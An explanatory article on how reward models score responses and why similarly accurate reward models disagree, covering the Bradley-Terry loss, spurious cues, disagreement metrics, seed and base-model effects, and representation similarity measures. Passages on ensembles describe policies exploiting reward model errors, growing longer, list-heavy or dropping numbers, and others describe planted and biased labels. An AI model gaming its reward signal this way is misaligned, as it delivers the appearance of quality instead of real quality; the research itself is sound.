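# Comparing the internal features of reward models that disagree

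## What a reward model is and how it computes a score

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single number, its score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that responses people are more likely to prefer should get higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The reward model scores qualities that a program can't check, such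 as style, tone and others that people value but struggle to write down as rules.

Two reward models of similar accuracy can put the same two answers in opposite order. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "freedom" 3.36 and "love" 2.28. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "love" 4.34, and "freedom" is not on its list of top tokens, the lowest of which scored 3.86. The two models ranked 19th and 31st on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The same developer trained both on the same preference data but started from different language models (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit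 Value Biases from Pretraining*).

Reward models also disagree on questions that have a correct answer, unlike the choice between love and freedom. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork reward model gave Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles, a higher score (−15.4) than Jack Sock, who did not win (−18.8). Another model, ArmoRM, scored Sock higher, with 0.035 to Cabal's 0.031. The two model families have similar general accuracy. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that version 0.2 of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was right on 93.5% of a curated set of preference pairs and ArmoRM was right on 94.2%.

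When two such models disagree, the questions are whether some identifiable property of the text, such as length, formatting or flattery, moves one model's score more than the other's, and whether a developer can remove that property's influence without damaging the rest of the model. Surface properties can affect scores enough to matter. The Llama-based model gave "love" 2.28 and "LOVE" 3.25, so capital letters alone close nine-tenths of the gap to "freedom". But capitalization can't explain the reversal, because "love" and "freedom" were both in lower case, and a property can only explain why two models order two answers differently if it differs between those answers.

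### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred response. A human annotator or a language model chooses the label. The label usually does not record how much better the preferred response is, or why.

To turn such labels into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response A to response B, given prompt x, depend only on the difference between the two scores:

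P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

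The loss is 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3, 0.69 for a pair with a margin of 0, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by 1. A pair's effect on the network's weights during training is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so a pair with a margin of 3 has about a tenth of the effect of a pair with a margin of 0.

This formula has no term for quality. If annotators tend to choose longer responses because those in the data happen to be more thorough, the network can lower the loss by raising the scores of either long responses or thorough ones. Length is much easier to compute. Once the network can use length to rank most pairs correctly by a wide margin, those pairs contribute little to the gradient, and it may never learn to tell a thorough answer from a padded one.

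### Why scores have no zero point

The loss leaves something undetermined. Take any reward model r and add to its scores an amount C(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so C(x) cancels in the margin, and r′ fits the data exactly as well as r. More data of the same kind cannot help, because every comparison stays within one prompt. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore doesn't mean that the poem is the better response. Raw scores from different models aren't comparable either. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models. The median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards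 a sum of zero.

Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, so the loss constrains how far apart scores lie. The spread still varies a great deal between models, which differ in training data, training settings and sometimes the form of the head. Across the ten models in the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found average scores from −30.4 to 16.6 on the same prompt, and variances from under 0.001 to about 12. Even models that differ only in their random training seed vary slightly. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), three such models reached 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% accuracy, with average margins of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46. A fair comparison between two reward models uses margins, and divides each model's margins by their typical size.

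### From a language model to a score

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. A language model cuts text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that the layer computes from the token and its context. A final output layer converts the last activation into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a linear map that has a single output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The stack of layers is called the body, and the new map is called the reward head. Training on preference pairs normally adjusts both.

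The head uses only the last layer's activation at the final token, which is usually an end-of-text marker. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens. In these networks, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final activation can reflect the whole response.

If h is that activation, the score is

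r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds the results. In the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, h and w have 4,096 entries each, so w is a tiny share of the network's eight billion parameters.

Geometrically, the score is a projection. The vector w picks out one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h reaches along it. Whatever part of h lies at right angles to w has no effect. For a pair of responses b cancels as well:

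margin = w·(h_A − h_B)

Reward models are easier to analyze than language models in one respect, because they have a single output and a known direction, w, that leads to it. Nadaf built a library of analysis tools around w for this reason. But only the last step is linear, and the body that produces h is not, so splitting a score into parts along w does not by itself show how the score would change if one of those parts changed inside the network.

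### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation had two entries instead of 4,096, and that the first increased with the correctness of a response and the second with its length. Response A is correct and short, while response B is long and contains an error. Models P and Q have the same body but different heads.

| | Activation | Model P: w = (2, 0.5), b = −1 | Model Q: w = (2, 1), b = −10 |
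|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | (3, 1) | 5.5 | −3 |
| Response B | (2, 4) | 5.0 | −2 |
| Margin, A minus B | (1, −3) | +0.5 | −1 |

Model P's score for A, for example, is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 5.5. Model P ranks A first, while model Q ranks B first. The negative sign of Q's scores does not affect these rankings, because b cancels when the margin is calculated.

The models disagree because their heads weight length differently relative to correctness. One lost unit of correctness is offset by four extra units of length in model P, but by only two in model Q. Response B has three more units of length than the other response and one less unit of correctness, so P scores it lower and Q scores it higher.

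On most pairs, the two models would prefer the same response. If the preferred response is better by two units and longer by one, model P gives a margin of 4.5 and model Q a margin of 5, so both are right. If the test set consists mainly of such pairs, P and Q get the same accuracy. They disagree only on pairs where the longer response is less correct.

Setting the length entry to zero gives both models a margin of +2 for A, which removes their disagreement. In real reward models, a single activation entry seldom has a meaning as clear as "length". The bodies of two reward models also usually differ, so entry 17 in one may not correspond to entry 17 in the other.

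### Cues and features

The example quietly used the word "length" for two things. One is a property of the text, which anyone can measure by counting words, with no reward model at hand. The other is a number inside the network that goes up when the text gets longer. It pays to keep separate names for them. A cue is a property of the text: its length, its use of Markdown formatting, whether it agrees with the user. A feature is something inside the model, usually a direction in activation space, that responds to a property of the text. (Usage in the literature is loose, and many papers write "feature" for both.)

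A reward model may have a feature that tracks length almost perfectly but doesn't affect the score, because its direction is at right angles to the weight vector w. A feature that seems to track length may also be responding to something that tends to come with length, such as bulleted lists. Researchers find features by fitting a direction to a cue they already suspect (a linear probe) or by breaking activations down into a large dictionary of features without naming a cue in advance (a sparse autoencoder).

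A spurious cue raises or lowers a response's score without making the response better or worse. Capital letters in "LOVE" are a clear example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that reward models may also respond to less visible cues, giving higher scores to assertive, upbeat or unhedged answers whether or not they are accurate.

Length is harder to classify because longer answers are only sometimes better. If a user asks for the side effects of a drug, an answer that lists six is longer and better than one that lists three. An answer that lists three and then repeats them in other words may be as long as the list of six, but it is no better than the list of three. A reward model that scores the six-item list above the three-item list is correct, even though its scores rise with length. It has a length problem only if it also scores the padded answer above the three-item list.

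*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a cue as any measurable function of the prompt and the response. A cue is spurious if it carries no further information about the response's true quality once the prompt and all the other cues on a chosen list are known. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the list and on the pool of responses. Length, for example, stands in for the number of distinct facts when that number is not on the list, and may well become spurious when it is added. Nobody observes true quality directly, so in practice deciding whether a cue is spurious takes careful comparisons and some judgement.

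### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model, here called the policy, writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selects for scoring errors as well as quality, because a response can win by being good or by being scored too high. If all n responses are equally good, the reward model's errors alone determine the choice. The choice also varies a lot between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best summary or chat reply out of 16 more than half the time.

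In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy itself. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses and subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the policy's starting point. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score / β)

The constant C(x) doesn't affect the relative probabilities of responses to a prompt, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Errors in the margin can change these probabilities greatly, because the margin is in an exponent. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and a spurious cue adds 0.5 to the score of one, that response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.1. Training also moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the preference data. For these responses,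 the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to its errors.

For the Wimbledon prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues report Skywork scores of −1.3 for Novak Djokovic and −19.3 for Robert Farah, though both won titles in 2019 and so are correct answers. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of Djokovic over Farah by about 66 million. Actual training runs stop well short of that optimum, but the scores push the model in that direction.

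## Measuring disagreement and finding where it enters training

On a labelled pair, two reward models conflict exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The rate of conflict therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which accuracy alone can't show:

conflict rate = P's error rate + Q's error rate − 2 × (share of pairs that both rank wrongly)

Two reward models that each rank 94% of pairs correctly could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 12% of them. At 70% accuracy, which is closer to what reward models reach on people's choices between summaries, the range is 0 to 60%. Adding a second accuracy benchmark doesn't help much in measuring disagreement. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the scores of 17 reward models on five evaluations and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98, so a model's standing on one mostly predicts its standing on the rest. Finding the conflicts requires comparing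 the models' choices on each pair. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named the general phenomenon, in which models with nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions, "predictive multiplicity".

### Putting margins on one scale

Both models first score at least two responses to each prompt in a set. Subtracting one response's score from another's for the same prompt gives a margin, in which the constant C(x) cancels. The analyst then divides each model's margins by their standard deviation on a fixed reference set of pairs that both models have scored.

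Suppose model P gives a pair a margin of +2.0 and model Q gives it −0.6. P's margins have a standard deviation of 2.0 on the reference set and Q's have one of 0.5, so the standardised margins are +1.0 and −1.2. Q therefore has the stronger preference relative to its usual range, even though its raw margin is smaller.

Margins should be rescaled without the usual step of subtracting the mean, because a margin of zero means even odds and should stay at zero. Many datasets list the preferred response first, which makes the average margin positive. Subtracting that average would make small correct margins look like errors. Shuffling the order of the two responses avoids this problem by bringing the mean close to zero.

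The choice of reference set also affects how large a preference looks. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the Llama-based GRM model scored "freedom" 1.08 higher than "love". Christian and colleagues report a variance of 2.6 for that model's scores over all the tokens their ten models share, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 for the margin between two random tokens. The preference for "freedom" is therefore 0.47 standard deviations. Many of the shared tokens are word fragments, code or emoji that nobody would offer as an answer. A reference set of plausible answers would probably have a smaller spread, which would make the same preference look larger.

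Standardising also removes the raw size of the margins, which carries information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, P's margin of +2.0 means an 88% chance that people prefer response A, while Q's −0.6 means a 35% chance. Q may have small margins because it has learned that people's choices in this domain are close to random. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that low score variance can hurt RLHF, as can low accuracy, and that the best reward model depended on which policy it was training. Two models with identical rankings could therefore train a policy quite differently. It makes sense to report each model's raw standard deviation next to the standardised results.

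### What to count, and on which responses

The simplest measure is the sign-flip rate, the share of pairs on which the two margins have opposite signs. On 500 independent pairs, a measured rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16.5% to 23.5%. For more than two models, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses ambiguity, the share of examples on which a set of similarly good models gives conflicting predictions. Adding models to the set cannot lower ambiguity, so it is comparable only between sets of the same size.

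When each prompt has many responses, a rank correlation is more convenient. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that two models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the sign-flip rate is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.55 means 22.5% of pairs flip. Spearman's correlation uses the ranks themselves, and one response that moves many places lowers it more than several that swap places with a neighbour. Either correlation should be computed within each prompt and then averaged, because pooling responses to different prompts would reintroduce C(x).

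Both correlations give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. Best-of-n selection uses only the top response, so it also helps to record how often two models score the same response highest out of n, which would happen 1/n of the time by chance.

Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt, and a single overall figure can hide this. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built reward models that add up weighted scores on 89 written criteria. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, two of their three versions agreed with ordinary neural reward models about as often as the neural models agreed with one another. On the other kinds of prompt, their agreement with the neural models was lower.

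The most important choice is which responses to test. Held-out preference pairs are a poor guide to the unfamiliar responses a policy writes once it is optimising the scores. A good test set therefore also includes winners of best-of-n selection, samples from policies at several stages of reinforcement learning, and responses from language models that were not used to produce the preference data. It should include equal numbers of responses selected with P and with Q, because selecting with P alone would fill the set with responses that P overrates and make Q look harsher than it is.

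### Near-ties and confident conflicts

Some sign flips mean very little. If the standardised margins are +0.05 and −0.03, both models score the two answers almost equally, and a tiny change in either margin would remove the flip. If the margins are +1.0 and −1.2, the models clearly prefer different answers.

A second distinction is whether the two answers differ in quality at all, and the size of the score margin is a poor guide to this. Viswanathan and colleagues define two probabilities that accuracy combines. Discriminative ability is the probability that a reward model scores the better of two answers higher by more than some tolerance. Specificity is the probability that it scores two equally good answers within that tolerance of each other. They tested four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 whose prompts have several correct answers, treating all correct answers as equally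 good and all wrong ones as equally bad. With a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores within a prompt, discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but specificity was only 35% to 45%. The models therefore scored equally good answers clearly apart more than half the time, so two such models will often give opposite rankings, both with clear margins, when neither answer is better.

The tolerances also clarify the Wimbledon reversal. For that prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues set the tolerance at 3 for Skywork and 0.008 for ArmoRM. Skywork's margin for Cabal, a champion, over Sock, who won nothing that year, is 3.4, just above its tolerance. ArmoRM's margin of −0.004 is within its tolerance. The apparent reversal is therefore a weak but correct preference in Skywork and a tie in ArmoRM.

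Another way to find ties is to estimate the model's own uncertainty. Viswanathan and colleagues score each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and use the variation to estimate the probability that two scores are effectively the same. They then group responses that probably tie. For the GRM reward model, this raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. For the older of two Skywork models, specificity rose from 42% to 53% and discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. They tuned the cut-offs for each model on 13 handwritten prompts, and most reward models are trained without dropout, so this is a rough estimate of uncertainty.

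If annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, a conflict between two reward models over that pair is weak evidence that either model is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined datasets that keep each annotator's judgement, and tested whether reward models can identify the pairs on which people split. For a Bradley-Terry model, the signal is |P(A preferred to B) − 0.5|, the distance from even odds.

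An analyst can set a threshold, such as 0.5 standard deviations, and count the flips in which both margins exceed it. Because the threshold is arbitrary, the analyst should report the count for several values. The flips that pass the threshold are the ones worth tracing inside the network, after someone has checked by hand which of them involve answers of different quality.

### What random seeds change

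Eisenstein and colleagues ran the founding experiment on where disagreement comes from. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times for each of three tasks, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were ranking summaries of Reddit posts, ranking chat replies, and judging whether a news summary is faithful to its source.

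On held-out data the 25 models were almost interchangeable. The standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on task and size. On fresh responses from a policy they were not. For the 3-billion-parameter models, this is how often two of them chose the same best response:

| Responses to choose from | Chance | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Chat replies, same pretraining seed | Chat replies, different pretraining seeds |
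|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 | 25% | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 6% | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 3% | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

With two responses, choosing differently is the same as a sign flip, so the flip rate for summaries is 14% when only the fine-tuning seed differs and 22% when the pretraining seed differs too. Differences from pretraining persist after fine-tuning on identical preference data, but changing the fine-tuning seed alone also produces substantial disagreement. Larger models were no more consistent. From the smallest size to the largest, the flip rate for summaries rose from 10% to 14% with a shared pretraining seed and from 19% to 22% without one.

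The same experiment shows that a reward model scores the summaries it selects higher than other reward models do. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave those winners an average of 2.63, and those with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement over a random summary therefore disappears when a model with a different pretraining seed does the scoring.

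Disagreement then grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy, had pairs of reward models rank them, and averaged the Spearman correlations between the rankings. The correlation fell during training, most of all when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak, and it was lower throughout for reward models with different pretraining seeds. Optimisation may lead the policy to write summaries whose scores the preference data barely constrain. Alternatively, the trained policy may write five similar summaries, whose rankings are unstable simply because their scores are close. Rank correlations can't distinguish these explanations, but counting confident conflicts at each stage could.

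T5 is an older design than the models behind today's chatbots, and 3 billion parameters is small. There is less evidence from newer models. The three seeds in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* differed by only 0.6 points in accuracy, but that gap is compatible with almost any rate of conflict. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that margins varied substantially even among ten reward heads on one shared Gemma body. Seeds evidently still matter, but it would be unwise to apply a figure like 22% to a current model without measuring it again.

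### What the base model contributes

Developers more often choose between base models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which differ in architecture, data and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), than between two seeds. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for every pair of ten public reward models over the tokens the two models share. All the correlations were positive, but they varied widely, and models with the same base, the same developer or a similar size tended to resemble each other. Whether two models shared a base model accounted on its own for 27% of the variance in their similarity.

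That 27% needs careful interpretation, because closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted similarity far better. Once the regression included leaderboard closeness, the base model's own contribution was small and no longer clearly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.10). Of the ten models, the three best-ranked were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the next six on Llama, and the last was a small Gemma. Leaderboard rank is therefore partly a proxy for the base model, and no regression on this sample can cleanly separate their effects.

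In a 2026 follow-up study, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual achievement, as in "freedom" or "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). They gave ten public reward models 54 versions of the greatest-thing question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This is evidence against a simple bonus for agency words wherever they appear, which would have kept the order the same.

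The difference is one of degree, with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues traced the pattern to the language models underneath. If Gemma gives a token probability p as the next word and Llama gives it q, their measure is

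½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the list, and the second is positive when Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does. On the original prompt, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last among about 85,000 shared tokens for one pair of small models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models. This leaning is therefore present before reward model training begins.

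Public reward models also differ in their preference data, so the team trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, settings and number of passes for both. The gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly 4,000 steps, and then stayed about constant until training ended at step 9,578. Replacing one preference collection with another made little difference, but adding data narrowed the gap. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, Llama and Gemma came close together only at about 100,000 pairs.

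Even that does not always work. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma's, and the gap between it and the other two had not closed after 100,000 pairs. The public GRM models saw more than 630,000 pairs and still show a striking gap, but their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve the base model's leanings.

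The controlled runs rule out preference data as the cause of the gap, but not size or instruction tuning, since Llama and Gemma differ in those too. The runs also used fixed random seeds, so they do not show how much the gap would vary between repeated runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the same leaning appears in public models, in two unrelated datasets and in the untuned language models. It is less certain how far the leaning extends to full-length answers, because almost all the evidence comes from single words.

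### Errors that all the models share

If reward models err in different ways, averaging several of them should cancel some of the errors. To an extent it does. Eisenstein and colleagues had ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter models choose the best of 64 summaries and compared the winners with ordinary output from the policy. A larger reward model preferred the winner 90.0% of the time when the five members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% for a single model. The judge had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that had never seen those data also favoured ensembles over single models. (Averaging the models' weights instead of their scores is a cheaper variant.)

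Other errors survived in the ensemble because every member made them. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but the share rose to around half for policies trained on the chat scores of three of the five reward models, or of the ensemble. Under the ensemble, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual faithfulness, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong. Subtracting the spread of the members' scores does not prevent these errors, because the spread is small when all five models overrate a response.

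Christian and colleagues found shared leanings in public models as well. They compared the ten models' rankings with one from EloEverything, a website whose visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of people, things and ideas. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Visitors placed "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the average rank across the models was about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that safety training data may be responsible, because names of minority groups appear so often in its rejected answers. EloEverything is an imperfect standard, since its visitors are self-selected, see pictures, and answer a vaguer question than the models did. Still, the models' agreement with one another is not good evidence that a ranking like this one is right.

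Biased labels can directly cause different reward models to share an error. Gaebler and colleagues flipped a controlled share of preferences between hiring recommendations to fit gender stereotypes. They then fine-tuned five reward models, ranging from a small DeBERTa network to one with 27 billion parameters, on the altered data. The models largely reproduced the bias, even though they were built on different base models.

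The arithmetic of margins explains why a comparison would miss it. Write each model's standardised margin as the effect of everything else plus a weight b times the difference in the cue between the two responses. Subtracting one model's margin from the other's leaves

(difference in everything else) + (b_P − b_Q) × (difference in the cue)

If both models weight the cue equally, its term is zero and it causes no disagreement, however much it damages a policy. Searching the disagreements can therefore find only cues that one model weights more heavily than the other. Finding a cue that both weight equally requires a standard from outside the models, such as new human judgements or pairs of responses edited to differ only in the cue.

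### Choosing pairs of models

To learn where a disagreement enters training, an analyst needs pairs of reward models that differ in only one respect, and few published pairs meet this condition exactly.

| What varies | A suitable pair | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Two runs from one base model with the same data and settings | Nothing |
| Pretraining seed | Reward models trained from the 15 T5 checkpoints that Eisenstein and colleagues released, five for each size | The sample of pretraining text |
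| Family of base model | The Llama and Gemma reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data | Size, tokenizer, pretraining data, instruction tuning |
| Amount of preference data | Two runs from one base model, on 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from one collection | Number of training steps |
| Size | Skywork-Reward-V2 models on Llama, with 8, 3 or 1 billion parameters | Version of Llama, pretraining |
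| A planted cue | Two runs from one base model, with the cue favoured in different shares of the labels | Nothing |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 series also includes models built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests both. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama versions varies the model family while keeping size nearly constant. Anyone using public models this way should first check that the developer trained both on the same data.

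Planted cues are useful because the analyst knows the right answer in advance. Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a planted cue from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using preference data in which either 10% or 20% of the pairs favoured answers with hedging words such as "possibly" over equally correct but confident ones. A method for explaining disagreements should recover the hedging cue from the two models before anyone relies on it to find unplanted cues.

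The first pairs to compare are those that differ only in fine-tuning seed, because they show how much disagreement is noise. Comparing one Llama-based model with one Gemma-based model can't show whether their disagreements come from the base models or would also appear between two runs on the same base. Training with three seeds on each of two base models produces six reward models, which form six pairs with the same base and nine with different bases. Because each model belongs to five pairs, the fifteen pairs carry less information than fifteen independent comparisons would. If the flip rate is no higher between models with different bases than between models with the same base, the choice of base model has added no measurable disagreement, and a difference between the two networks' internal features would need some other explanation.

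## Comparing whole representations

When two reward models rank the same two responses in opposite order, the difference arises in their bodies, their heads, or both. An analyst can start looking for it by running the same few thousand responses through both models and recording every layer's activations. A layer's activations for the whole set of inputs make up its representation, and several measures can quantify how similar two representations are.

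### Why neurons do not match by index

A neuron, in this context, is one entry of an activation vector. Comparing entry 17 in one model with entry 17 in the other fails because the order of the entries is arbitrary. If a developer swapped entries 17 and 902 of the final activation, and swapped the same two weights in the reward head, no score would change. The same holds for any invertible matrix M that mixes the entries, as long as the head undoes the mixing:

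(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = w·h

Here M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The training loss depends only on scores, so it can't favour one arrangement over another. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the activations vary more, so stretching the activations affects it, but rotating them does not. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that with the usual random starting weights, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. We therefore shouldn't expect two runs from scratch to end up with the same axes.

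Two networks can also spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of tiny networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the seed. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features. Yet for almost every neuron, the weights on the shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its closest match in the other network. Correlations can be this low when neurons mix features differently. For example, a neuron that responds equally to three unrelated features has a correlation of only 1/√3, or 0.58, with a neuron that responds to just one of them.

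Yamins and Nayebi (2026), however, proved in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks have no spare neurons and solve a hard enough task, a perfect linear match at two adjacent layers forces their neurons to match one to one. The matched neurons may still differ in order and scale, so a neuron's index doesn't identify its match in the other network. The proof also relies on each neuron passing through a nonlinear function, whereas a reward model's final activation goes straight into a linear head.

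If two reward models are fine-tuned from the same base model, entry 17 of the representation probably has a similar role in both, because they start with the same body and the same order of neurons, and fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. The entry has no shared meaning in models with different pretraining seeds or different base models.

### Four measures

Let X be a table with one row per response and one column per neuron of the first model, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second model. Both tables must have the same responses in the same order, but the two models may have different numbers of neurons. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean from the values in that column.

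Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the responses are most correlated. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A direction that explains almost none of the variance counts as much as one that explains most of it, so noise in low-variance directions can lower the average. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version that first discards the directions with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.

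CCA also needs a lot of data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity index unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, cannot tell representations apart once a layer has as many neurons as there are examples. CCA would generally find a perfect match between any two models with 4,096-entry activations if it were run on 2,000 responses.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons by comparing responses instead. For each model it takes the dot product of every two responses' activations, which gives a table of which responses the model treats as similar. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. In the linear version, which is the usual one, the same number comes directly from X and Y:

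CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in terms of each representation's principal directions, where each overlap between two directions is multiplied by the variance along both. A shared direction with ten times the variance of another in both models therefore counts a hundred times as much.

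Procrustes distance rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give the squared distance as

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the analyst first scales X and Y so that each has a norm of 1, d² runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for no overlap at all.

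Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The analyst runs the lower layers of model P, passes their output through a trained affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), and feeds it to the upper layers of model Q. If the hybrid performs about as well as Q, P's layer contains the information Q's upper layers need. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) tried this on image networks that differed only in their starting weights. One affine layer was enough to match them closely, according to a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. For reward models, a map trained on preference labels could learn part of the task, so it is safer to train the map to reproduce Q's scores and test it on new prompts.

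| Measure | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| CCA and SVCCA | Any invertible linear change, including stretching; SVCCA also ignores low-variance directions | To ask whether two layers hold the same information in some linear form, given many more responses than neurons |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale and, in practice, most small directions | To find corresponding layers in models of different width or design |
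| Procrustes distance | Rotation and, after scaling, overall size | To compare layers of equal width when smaller directions may matter |
| Stitching | Anything the upper layers do not use | To check whether one model's activations can do the other's job |

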